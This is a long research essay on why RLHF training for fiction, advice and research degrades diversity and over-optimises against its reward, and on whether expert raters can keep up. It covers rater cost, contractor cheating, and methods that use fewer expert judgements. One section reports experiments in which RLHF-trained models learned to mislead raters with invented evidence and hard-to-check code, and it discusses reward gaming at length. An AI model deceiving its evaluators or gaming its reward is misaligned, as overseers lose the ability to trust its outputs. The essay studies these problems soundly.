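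These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to one request would normally be. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that Jiang and colleagues used only answers to unrelated requests as a baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, 20–32% of such pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after this correction. Neither study collected people's answers to the same requests, so it is unclear whether models repeat themselves more than a group of human writers would.

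The comparison of time to a river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models, and in 90.2% of the older answers they re-examined. But there were also 36 other comparisons, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so this example makes the problem look worse than it usually is.

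### Ratings, example texts and pretraining

No single group of raters can explain why models from different companies produce similar output. The companies' raters may share typicality bias, but the models also learn from much of the same writing and sometimes from one another's outputs. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) asked six models from three families for words as unrelated to one another as possible. Each model's ten most common words made up about a quarter of the output, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most common in all three families. The result shows that models share habits, but not which stage of training created them.

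Comparing a model before and after each training stage gives better evidence of what reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research in which imitating example answers preserved variety and preference training reduced it. For between 40% and 79% of the questions on a test called TruthfulQA, all the answers produced after preference training meant the same thing. TruthfulQA asks factual questions, where agreement can be a good sign, so the result may not apply to fiction. The paper also cites evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces variety compared with imitation alone.

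But training a model to imitate examples can cause clichés too. Hamilton and Mimno, whose work the paper also describes, traced a recurring story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Collecting better ratings wouldn't have removed those stories. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that models trained on examples can produce writing that is either more varied or less varied than those examples, depending on the model and the data.

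Pretraining probably determines which answers are most common at first, and example texts add some clichés. Preference training then makes the common answers more common, partly because raters favour them and partly because nothing in the reward stops the model from repeating an answer that scored well. Nobody seems to have measured how much each of these contributes for the same model and kind of writing.

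### Which remedy corrects which error?

A penalty for drifting from the starting model limits every kind of change, including both errors and improvements. In the four-joke example, a penalty four times as strict would leave the rarest joke at 6% instead of 1%. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early and gave no better quality for a given amount of drift. Raychev and colleagues tried five levels of strictness for fiction, and the least strict produced the best writing by the gold model's ratings, which peaked at 1,122 compared with 357 for the strictest.

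The right amount of drift seems to depend on how many comparisons the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the best achievable gain in quality is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, so it increases the achievable gain by only about 41%. The allowed divergence should grow just as slowly. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people, the square root of ln M fitted the results closely. A plain ln M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but either way the returns diminish quickly.

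The reward keeps rising after quality peaks, so early stopping needs a separate measure of quality. In one experiment, Ye and Benton had their stand-in expert check outputs every 50–100 steps and stopped training when its scores fell. They found over-optimisation hard to reverse, so the checks need to be frequent. These checks catch errors that the reward model makes and the expert doesn't. If the expert has the same weakness for ornament as the original raters, it will keep approving the work as it gets worse.

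Another remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores, which is called an ensemble. Averaging the scores reduces errors that differ between the models, but not errors they share. Suppose quality has a variance of 1, the shared error has a variance of 1, and each reward model adds an independent error with a variance of 1. With one model, a third of any gain in score is real. With the average of five, the share is 1/(1 + 1 + 0.2), or 45%, and adding more models can't raise it above 50%. Reward models that learn from the same ratings will share the raters' biases, so an ensemble can't remove those. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation, including a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says they "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem.

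Fresh ratings help with a different part of the error. As the model changes, its outputs become less like those in the original comparisons, and new ratings teach the reward model about the new outputs. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, should raise the final gold score by

c × d × ln k

Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. The calculation assumes a and c stay the same in every round. New rounds don't reduce the errors included in a, such as random noise in the scores. They don't correct the raters' biases either, because the same people will probably reward the same ornament again. However, Ye and Benton got much further by repeatedly refreshing their stand-in expert's feedback.

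Baldo and colleagues tried to repair a reward model by retraining it on examples of the faults it had encouraged. For the counselling task, they added about 15,000 comparisons to the original 30,000. The reward model's test accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. In a new training run, the counselling score rose and then fell as before, and most of the faults were new. However, the researchers built the extra comparisons automatically, using the old reward model and an AI judge, so this doesn't show what new ratings from psychologists would have achieved.

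None of these remedies directly rewards variety. Rewarding it requires looking at many outputs together. In Baldo and colleagues' own method, a language model reads 32 outputs from different prompts every five training steps and describes any suspicious pattern that the reward seems to encourage. An AI judge then deducts points from outputs that fit the description. With this method, the story writer finished at 60.5 on the benchmark instead of 54.8, and the counselling model at 3.80 instead of 3.37. Human experts could look for such patterns too if companies occasionally showed them twenty stories at once and asked what the stories had in common. Either way, the reviewer can only find a pattern that has already started to spread, and has to recognise it as a fault.

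## What happens when work is better than the rater can judge?

Raters can teach a model only what they can see. While the model writes worse than they do, this hardly matters, because they notice most of its faults. As it catches up, they may miss more of what separates a good answer from a very good one.

### Recognising merit, missing it and mistaking it for a fault

Most people who can tell a gripping novel from a dull one couldn't have written either. When raters can recognise work they couldn't produce, their feedback can teach a model to do better than any of them. This was probably true of the trained readers who chose a fine-tuned model's prose over that of their fellow writers.

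A rater may also see only part of what makes a work good. A junior lawyer comparing two memos can confirm that both cite the right cases, but may not notice that one frames the dispute in a way the other side will struggle to answer. If the memos are equal in everything the lawyer can see, the choice is random. The reward model then learns nothing about framing, and training optimizes for whatever the lawyer does see, including length and polish.

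A rater can mistake a strength for a fault. Suppose a rater is comparing two legal memos, and the better one concedes a weak point on its first page because judges tend to trust a lawyer who does that. A rater who has never argued in court may think the concession is a blunder and choose the other memo. Training on that choice will teach the model to stop conceding weak points.

The same rater can recognise one merit of a memo, miss another and object to a third, all in a single vote.

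### How many votes would it take?

What matters for training is how often a rater picks the better of two works. Someone who recognises the difference is right well over half the time, someone who can't see it is right about half the time, and someone who takes the merit for a fault is right less than half the time. The usual remedy for unreliable raters is to ask more of them and go with the majority. If each is right with probability p and they judge independently, the number of votes needed for the majority to be right 95% of the time is roughly

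n ≈ 2.7 × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

| Each rater is right | Votes needed | Time at 20 minutes a vote |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 9 | 3 hours |
| 60% | about 65 | 22 hours |
| 55% | about 270 | 90 hours |
| 51% | about 6,800 | 2,270 hours |

In the last row, settling a single comparison takes more than a year of full-time work. At exactly 50%, no number of votes is enough.

When raters are right less than half the time, adding votes makes the majority verdict less accurate. If each rater is right 45% of the time, a majority of nine is right 38% of the time, a majority of 101 about 16%, and a majority of 269 about 5%. This is half of Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. People usually quote the other half, that a large group of fairly good judges is almost always right.

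The figures in the table are also optimistic, because raters from the same profession tend to miss the same things. If any two raters' verdicts have a correlation of 0.05, even an unlimited number of raters gives no more information than about 20 independent ones. If each rater is right 55% of the time, the majority would be right at most about two-thirds of the time, however many the company hired.

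Adding raters can lower accuracy even when the average rater is right more than half the time. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on half of the pairs and 30% of the time on the other half, where the better work does something unfamiliar. A single rater would be right 55% of the time overall. A very large panel deciding by majority vote would get the familiar pairs right and the unfamiliar ones wrong, for an accuracy of 50%.

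A reward model pools evidence across pairs, so it doesn't need thousands of votes on each one. If raters favour good framing only 51% of the time, a hundred thousand comparisons that differ in framing are enough to reveal that preference. But the reward model can learn a consistent mistake just as easily, such as a 51% preference for the worse framing.

### The models that became more convincing

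*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes the best-known experiment on raters who fall behind a model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models on two tasks with known answers, then asked people whether the models' work was correct.

In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide. Panels of three to five people with no time limit had already established the right answers. In the other task, ten computer science or electronics students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests.

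The researchers trained two question-answering models. One used a reward learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other used a reward learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because their raters usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

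| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters wrong: before, after training | Wrong answers approved: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. The raters were still making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on questions before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. In the first row, they were wrong more often than right after training. If all the questions were equally hard, a majority vote of nine such raters would have been right only 30% of the time.

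The trained question-answering models invented more believable evidence and stopped contradicting themselves halfway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so raters relied on their own tests, and many faulty programs passed all of those tests. One such program passed 27% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's version passed 58% but failed the first test a rater tried.

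Later work has undermined part of this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the question-answering model was given only the first few hundred tokens of each passage during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, this cut out the information needed to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward models were never given the passage. Since the model usually couldn't find the right answer and its reward didn't depend on the passage, it could learn little except how to sound right.

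Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, uncut passages, a newer model and written-out reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They retested only this setting and did not repeat the human study. The programming task was affected less, with about a third of its problem descriptions cut short. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, because real raters often can't read everything either.

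The study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It is better evidence about raters, because experienced readers with the passage in front of them approved about two-thirds of the wrong arguments, regardless of how the training produced them. The flaw in the setup was that the reward was computed without the passage. Such a reward is much like a rating from someone who can't see why one memo is better, because both leave the model to improve at something other than what was intended.

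### What an answer key reveals

Both the original result and its correction depended on knowing the right answers. Without them, the table above would have only its approval column, and the 14-point rise would look like successful training. Checking a few outputs by hand might not help because, as Wen and colleagues point out, developers can be fooled in the same way as raters.

A team training a model to write stories has only the raters' approval to go by. If approval rises, the stories may be better, or the model may only have become better at pleasing hurried readers. If approval levels off, the model may have stopped improving, or it may have improved in ways the raters can't see. Tests built from expert preferences, like Anthropic's benchmark of AI safety proposals, can't distinguish these cases, because a model loses points for disagreeing with the experts even when its judgment is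 better than theirs.

### Choosing experiments and advising executives

Some work that usually relies on judgement still produces a measurable result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used such results to compare AI models with expert researchers at choosing experiments. Each of its eight tasks set a problem in AI development, such as selecting training data, and scored the final result numerically. The person or model being tested only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same separate AI agent wrote and ran the code for every participant, so programming skill made little difference.

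At least two experts from a group of 24 attempted each task, after 4 to 16 hours of paid background reading, and the best attempt set the standard. Everyone could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. If the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model had a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier averaged 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months.

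The model's advantage could show without any expert approving of its choices, and some experts might well have disapproved. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see how much results varied by chance, whereas the strongest human attempts measured this variation at the start and ignored any improvement smaller than that. A rater would have had good reason to mark the model down for this, and Jaffe and Sherburn also count it as a weakness. Yet the model's average multiplier was about 1.7, though the range included 1.

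Nobody tested whether experts could pick the better of two plans before the results were in. There is some reason to think they could have. An AI grader examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component new to the research literature. Most of the better ones combined or adapted known methods, as the experts' own submissions did. The models seem to have won by choosing well among familiar options, and experts can at least follow such plans.

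The advantage also depended partly on having a clear score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts didn't try the hidden-score version, so their results might have fallen too. But subjective work is always more like the hidden-score version.

TasteVal doesn't measure how well models choose which problem to work on, which may be harder for them than designing the experiments. Hall and Myers (2026) report in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

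Experts still did much better than AI models in *EuroExec*, a test of business advice (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026). Forty-seven professionals wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own careers, each with a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do. Two experts then judged every answer without knowing who wrote it. They counted a question as solved if the answer met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 on general qualities such as reasoning. The best of six models, Fable 5, solved 56.9%. The professionals also answered 33 of their own questions and solved 92.4%. Judges ranked the human answer above all six models' answers 74% of the time.

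The real gap is probably smaller, because the people who wrote the human answers had also written the checklists. Their answers met 95% of the criteria, compared with 62% for Fable 5 across all the questions, but the scores for general qualities were much closer, at 4.33 and 4.14. Authors also had to rewrite their questions, taking about 30 attempts on average, until a weaker AI model met no more than 60% of the checklist. This favours questions on which models and authors disagree. Two judges put a given pair of answers in the same order only about two-thirds of the time.

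*TasteVal* and *EuroExec* conflict less than their headline results suggest. Opus 4.8 was tested in both and didn't beat the experts in either. It solved 34% of the business questions in *EuroExec* and had a multiplier of 0.84 on the experiments in *TasteVal*. Opus 5.5 did beat the experts in *TasteVal*, but it wasn't tested in *EuroExec*.

The two studies also used different kinds of evidence. Nobody followed the advice in *EuroExec* to see what happened. If a model had spotted something that every judge missed, the study would have recorded its answer as worse. Still, the judges found plenty wrong with the models' answers, and the human answers were clearly better by their criteria. Models can probably still learn a lot from expert feedback on that kind of advice.

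### Can a story be better than anyone can tell?

Results can overrule experts about an experiment, but no measurement overrules readers about a story. That suggests an argument that raters can never fall behind on truly subjective work:

1. The quality of such work consists in the response of suitable judges.
2. So no work can be better than human judges can tell.
3. So human raters will always be good enough.

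David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), compares beauty to colour. We call the colour an object shows in daylight to a healthy eye its true colour, even if colour exists only in the mind. Beauty also depends on a response, but some people are poor judges of poems, just as someone with a fever is no judge of flavours. Philosophers now call such properties response-dependent.

Hume says that suitable judges have good sense, a delicate taste, practice, wide experience of comparing works, and no prejudice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, he finally identifies the standard of taste with the joint verdict of such judges. A long-standing objection is that this is circular, because it defines good art by good judges and good judges by their ability to recognise good art. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, replies that Hume has a way of identifying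 good art that doesn't rely on the judges' verdict. If Windsor is right, even Hume doesn't make quality depend on the judges alone.

For fiction, it is still plausible that quality depends on how readers respond. If a novel contained a numerical pattern too intricate for any reader to feel its effect, it would be odd to call the pattern a literary merit. This view also fits the suggestion that AI may be unable to surpass people where the standard is a taste that people share but can't put into words.

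It is much less plausible for advice and research. A proposal whose experiment can't answer its question is bad, even if every reviewer admires it. The quality of a legal memo also depends partly on whether its reasoning will work in court. For this kind of work, the argument fails at its first step because a model can be better than every judge thinks it is.

Even if the quality of fiction depends on how suitable judges respond to it, a story can be better than any actual reader has noticed. On the usual modern version of this view, a work is good if it *would* please suitable judges under the right conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such properties to brittleness, since a vase can be brittle even if nobody ever breaks it. Similarly, a story can be excellent before anyone has read it under the right conditions, though its quality is still limited to what ideal readers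 would respond to.

Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a large barrel. Both say it is good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and there is an old key on a leather strap at the bottom. Hume adds that their taste would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the barrel, only harder to prove. In a majority vote, the other drinkers would have wrongly decided that the wine tasted of neither leather nor iron.

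Philosophers disagree about whether Hume held the modern view. The encyclopedia lists Savile, Mothersill and Levinson among those who read him this way, but gives reasons to doubt their reading. One is that Hume denied that anyone can infer beauty before feeling a response to it. If Hume was right, a reward model that scores stories nobody has read could at most predict how readers will respond.

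Suitable judges can also disagree. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) interprets the judges' joint verdict as including blameless differences of taste. In that case, there may be no fact about which of two excellent stories is better, and a rater who prefers one of them isn't missing anything.

### Is a paid rater a suitable judge?

Even if both earlier steps are right and good enough human judges exist for every story, a company still has to hire them and give them the conditions they need. Hume thought such critics were rare. He also thought anyone judging an important work should read it more than once, because a "flutter or hurry of thought" on the first reading hides how the parts relate.

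A rater with twenty minutes to compare two 2,500-word stories would have time to read each about once at an ordinary pace, with none left to reread or think. The researchers who judged AI safety proposals had about six minutes to consider each one on their own. The *EuroExec* judges had unusually long, about five hours for six answers, or 50 minutes each.

Experts do better on Hume's other requirements. Companies hire editors instead of passers-by for their practice in judging and comparing work, but an editor needs to compare a story with the best work they know as well as with the other story on the screen. Freedom from prejudice is harder to ensure, because raters who guess that a story was written by AI may judge it more harshly or more leniently.

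Companies could test raters for delicacy of taste with something like Hume's key. To find people who can detect subtle faults, they could alter a story so that a character knows something she hasn't yet learned, then see which raters notice. Testing for subtle merits is harder, but a company could take a fine published story, replace its ending or its best image with a competent one, and see who prefers the original. Raters who recognise the story would spoil the test, so the stories would need to be obscure.

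### Rereading, time and later results

Rereading may help more than adding raters. Suppose a second reading takes another 20 minutes and raises a rater's accuracy from 55% to 60%. The number of votes needed falls from about 270 to about 65, which halves the total time even though each vote takes twice as long. These accuracy figures are invented, but a company could estimate the effect by asking some raters for a verdict after each reading. If second readings tend to shift choices in the same direction, the first readings probably missed something, but if the choices scatter, rereading has mostly exposed noise. A shared shift could also mean that raters come to prefer what is familiar, so it would help to include a few pairs whose difference in quality is already known.

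The passage of time can reveal quality that closer attention can't. Hume argued that fashion or a famous name can make a bad poet popular for a while, but that only good work earns "durable admiration", as Homer's has over two thousand years. A company can't wait that long, and which works survive depends partly on publishers and schools. But the company could ask raters a month after reading a set of stories which ones they remember or would read again. The model that wrote the stories may be out of date by then, but the company could still learn something from the answers about what good stories have in common.

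People may judge advice differently once they see its results. *RLHS* (2025) reports a study in which people made marketplace decisions with help from AI models. They were often less satisfied with models trained by ordinary RLHF after learning how their decisions had turned out. This drop was smaller for models trained on feedback that took simulated outcomes into account.

Results are noisy as well. If one adviser's clients do well 60% of the time and another's do well 50% of the time, each adviser needs about 130 clients before we can be 95% sure of ranking the better one higher. That is far fewer than the 6,800 votes needed when raters are right 51% of the time, and results can still show which adviser is better when most raters prefer the worse one. But the clients have to be comparable, and a family that follows one counsellor's advice normally can't find out how another's would have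 worked. Jaffe and Sherburn avoided this because they could give the same problem to a model and an expert and run both sets of experiments.

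## Can enough expert judgement be gathered?

An expert who can judge stories or legal memos well can still read only a limited number of them. AI companies have dealt with this mainly by paying more people, recruited through what is now a large industry. The industry can supply many hours of work, but there is good reason to doubt how carefully people can read under the conditions it offers.

### The rating business in late 2026

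AI companies often find their expert raters through middlemen. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) describes Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing recruiting bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names OpenAI and Meta among such firms' customers. Josh Dzieza (2026), who interviewed more than 30 of the workers for *The Verge*, reports that three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to match foreign engineers with technology companies. They changed the business after AI developers kept asking for professionals who could produce training data. In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of 2025. Foody, Mercor's chief executive, adds in an announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), that large companies outside the AI industry now buy the same services.

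It is hard to say how many experts do this work, because companies count them differently. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (Kelley, 2026), a New York Times report. That averages about $133 each, or less than three hours' work at $50 an hour. Mercor also claims more than five million experts in its network, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. On a given day, it pays well under 1% of them. Scale AI claims over 700,000 people with degrees. Such totals count people who have signed up, so they are a poor guide to how much judgement a developer can buy.

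Pay varies widely. AITraining.jobs, a site that collects job adverts, listed typical rates of $35 to $150 an hour on 5 December 2026, with a median of $50 (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*). Its companion page, *The AI Training Rate Card*, shows $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents. A few contractors make $1,000 an hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). These rates cover only hours worked, and many contractors spend a lot of time waiting for work.

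### From rating answers to writing criteria

Some contractors still rate answers much as contractors did in 2022. *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, a 404 Media report (Cox, 2026), describes hundreds of contractors who read real conversations with ChatGPT, summarise what the user seems to want, then rate and critique several possible replies. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review.

But much of the expensive work is now writing rubrics. Dzieza traces this to an industry worry that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable enough to be useful. Programming was the exception because it had automatic tests, so companies began paying professionals to write something like a test for everything else. On one Mercor project, several hundred people made up questions a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each and listed in detail what made it ideal.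 Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

Experts are also hired for jobs other than writing rubrics. Some grade other people's rubrics, or write out the reasoning behind an ideal answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking aloud. Others write "stumpers", requests that the current model gets wrong. Teams of consultants and lawyers invent companies, with a hundred or more emails, presentations and forecasts, so that another team can test models inside them. One advert asked for an expert in the humour of North American teenagers who could explain the jokes in clear and logical language. Many people can probably recognise what teenagers find funny, but far fewer could explain it that way.

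Professionals hired to train AI models won't necessarily use their professional judgement. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* quotes a journalist whose job is to check AI-generated videos for visual errors and inappropriate content, and who said, "I feel like I'm not using journalism skills at all."

### Less time for harder tasks

Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed said that as a project went on, the demands grew, the time limits shrank and the pay fell. One contractor's second rubric-writing project was almost identical to her first, but she also had to stump the model in the same amount of time, for $8 an hour less. A retail specialist's time limit per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. Wilkins reports in *Short Changed* that companies including Mercor have scrapped thousands of contracts and restarted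 the work at much lower rates.

The software that measures working time may also discourage careful reading. Mercor's contractors use a program, Insightful, that records everything they do on their computers. If they go a few minutes without typing, it displays a prompt to confirm they have been working, and the company may not pay for time that the program classes as unproductive. Someone rereading a story might not type for ten minutes. One television writer told Dzieza that he switched the program off while reading instructions so that he would look faster, and worked unpaid when he ran over the limit. If many people do this, the company's records will understate how long the work takes, and its time limits will look long enough.

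Contractors also know very little about what their judgements are for. Managers usually call the customer only "the client" and often don't explain a project's purpose. This matters more for judging a story than for checking a sum, because an editor would normally want to know who will read the story.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

The retail specialist eventually switched off the monitoring software and asked two chatbots how to change her request so they would fail it. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-written and, if it did, told it to make the request sound more human.

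Other contractors have done the same. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than 10,000 people. Two of them knew of people who had lost their jobs for using AI. One had used AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Another said that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught". Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that it bans the practice and immediately removes anyone it catches from the project. These accounts don't show what share of the data is affected, because nobody can count the people who weren't caught.

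A developer who pays for an expert's opinion but receives a chatbot's ends up training on the chatbot's taste. Suppose experts choose the more ornate of two stories 40% of the time, while a popular chatbot chooses it 80% of the time. The table shows how the reward model's preference, calculated with the Bradley–Terry rule, changes when one vote in ten isn't an honest opinion.

| Source of 10% of the votes | Votes for the ornate story | Score of ornate story relative to plain one |
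|---|---|---|
| Experts, like the rest | 40% | −0.41 |
| People clicking at random | 41% | −0.36 |
| Saboteurs who reverse their real choice | 42% | −0.32 |
| People using the chatbot | 44% | −0.24 |

The chatbot does more damage than the saboteurs because its preference is stronger than the experts' and always in the same direction. If more than a quarter of the votes come from the chatbot, the reward model will score ornate stories higher. A fourth contractor told Cox about sometimes choosing the worst answer on purpose, but sabotage probably takes many more people to do as much harm.

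The damage to rubrics is different. A chatbot asked for the criteria of a good legal memo will list the ones it has already learned, which the developer could have had for almost nothing. The developer is paying for the criteria a lawyer would have added.

### What can quality checks catch?

Some OpenAI contractors check other contractors' work. The instructions Cox obtained call AI-detection software unreliable and forbid these reviewers to use it. Instead, they look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and tasks finished suspiciously fast, and judge "the overall pattern, not one clue". Reviewers don't tell contractors why they suspect them, because that would help the contractors hide their use of AI.

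Reviewers can sometimes detect cheating in a long critique or rubric from its wording and punctuation. When an expert only chooses between two stories, reviewers can check only how quickly the expert chose, and a cheat can get around that by waiting before clicking.

Companies can hide a few pairs with a known answer among the real ones, such as a story and a copy whose ending no longer makes sense. That should expose people who click at random or choose the worse story on purpose. It won't expose most people who let a chatbot choose for them, because a good chatbot will spot the broken ending.

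Checking whether raters agree with their colleagues catches cheating only while it is rare. In the example above, two experts agree 52% of the time, two chatbot users 68% and an expert and a chatbot user 44%. If fewer than a quarter of raters use the chatbot, the chatbot users will agree with their colleagues less often than the experts do, so the company can spot them. If more than a quarter use it, the experts will look unreliable, and the company will start removing them instead.

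A better test might be to run the popular chatbots on the same pairs and look for raters who match one of them too closely. If honest experts match a chatbot on 60% of pairs and people who copy it match on 95%, over 50 pairs the experts will average 30 matches and the copiers 47 or 48, so the copiers will be easy to spot. Someone who copies only one answer in five will average 33 or 34, and plenty of honest experts will match that often by chance. The test will also become less useful if chatbots get better at predicting what experts prefer.

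Removing the reason for cheating may be a more reliable remedy. The retail specialist had the knowledge the client was paying for, but she started using chatbots after her time limit was cut by more than half.

### What would 3,000 judgements cost?

An editor who reads 250 words a minute needs eight minutes to read twice through a 1,000-word story from Ye and Benton's experiment, and might spend another 12 writing a critique and choosing a score. At $50 an hour, the median advertised rate, each 20-minute judgement costs about $17.

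| | 3,000 judgements | 100,000 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 1,000 | 33,333 |
| Cost at $50 an hour | $50,000 | $1.67 million |
| Cost at $150 an hour | $150,000 | $5 million |
| Time for 100 editors working 20 hours a week | half a week | 17 weeks |

These figures leave out the middleman's fee and any checking, and asking three editors about each story would triple them. Even so, $1.67 million is less than half of what Mercor pays its contractors in a day. A large AI company could easily afford to do this for short stories. Time is more of a problem, because the judgements have to keep up with the model as it changes, and 17 weeks is too long to hold up a training run.

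Research proposals are a harder case. If a reviewer needs four hours for each and charges $150 an hour, 3,000 reviews cost $1.8 million and 100,000 cost $60 million. Suppose 200 people know the field well enough and can each spare 100 hours a year. Together they can review 5,000 proposals a year, so 3,000 reviews would take about seven months and 100,000 would take 20 years. Higher pay might persuade these people to spare more hours, but it wouldn't increase the number who know the field well enough.

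### Learning more from each judgement

Ye and Benton looked for ways to train a model with far fewer expert judgements. Their method trains the language model against a cheap proxy reward from a second, fairly weak model acting as a judge. The researchers pause training when the expert's scores show that more of it is making the work worse (over-optimisation). The expert then writes detailed feedback on fresh outputs, the researchers use it to improve the proxy, and the cycle repeats.

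They tried this on two tasks. In the story-writing task, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote stories on suggested topics, with 500 prompts for training and 150 for testing. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment that one person could finish in about a week. The roughly 360 proposals came from two fellowship programmes. Two stronger AI models stood in for the human expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the research plans. Each wrote a long critique before giving a score out of 100.

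Ye and Benton compared methods that used fewer expert gradings with training directly on the expert's scores, which took roughly 100,000 gradings. Direct training produced a gain of 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans. They call this gain the performance gap and report how much of it each of the other methods recovered.

| How the proxy learned from the expert | Stories: gap recovered | Stories: saving in gradings | Plans: gap recovered | Plans: saving in gradings |
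|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (expert only decided when to stop) | 8% | not given | 39% | not given |
| Rubrics in its prompt | up to 35% | 50 times fewer | about 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on critiques, smaller batches | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on critiques, larger batches | 100% | 3 times fewer | 100% | not given |

To write the rubrics, the expert model compared its own gradings of ten outputs with the proxy's and wrote instructions to make the proxy grade more like it. Ye and Benton generated 20 rubrics for stories, kept the three that best reproduced the expert's judgements and averaged the scores they produced. The process used about 3,000 gradings, most for choosing between rubrics and checking progress. Almost all the benefit came from the first update. After that, training had changed the stories to the point where rewording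 the instructions no longer helped much. For research plans, the rubrics did no better than the proxy's original prompt.

Fine-tuning trains the proxy itself to write the expert's critiques and scores. It needs a large first batch of gradings, since training on only a few examples made the proxy agree with the expert less than before. In the version for stories that used the fewest gradings, the expert graded 3,000 stories at the start and 1,500 more after every 500 training steps. If the full run took 150,000 gradings, as the 50-fold saving implies, then closing 80% of the gap took about 7,500 gradings and closing all of it took about 50,000. At $17 per grading, that is roughly $125,000 and $830,000.

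The critiques seem to have mattered more than the scores. When Ye and Benton trained a proxy on scores alone, with as much data as in the larger batches, over-optimisation set in within 200 steps of every update. A proxy trained on critiques without scores did as well as one trained on both. A plausible reason is that a score of 62 doesn't show whether the dialogue or the ending was at fault. But the score-only proxy also produced its number directly, while the others wrote a critique first, which may explain part of the result.

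Ye and Benton tried two ways of choosing which outputs to show the expert, and neither produced better rubrics than picking at random. One chose the outputs that the proxy scored least consistently, and the other chose those on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most. They tested this only with feedback placed in the proxy's prompt and a pool of about 100 outputs, so careful selection might still help with fine-tuning.

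### The expert was another AI model

The experiment used a stand-in instead of human experts, so much remains untested. Ye and Benton acknowledge that the stand-in simplifies real expert preferences, and there are several reasons to think it made the task easier.

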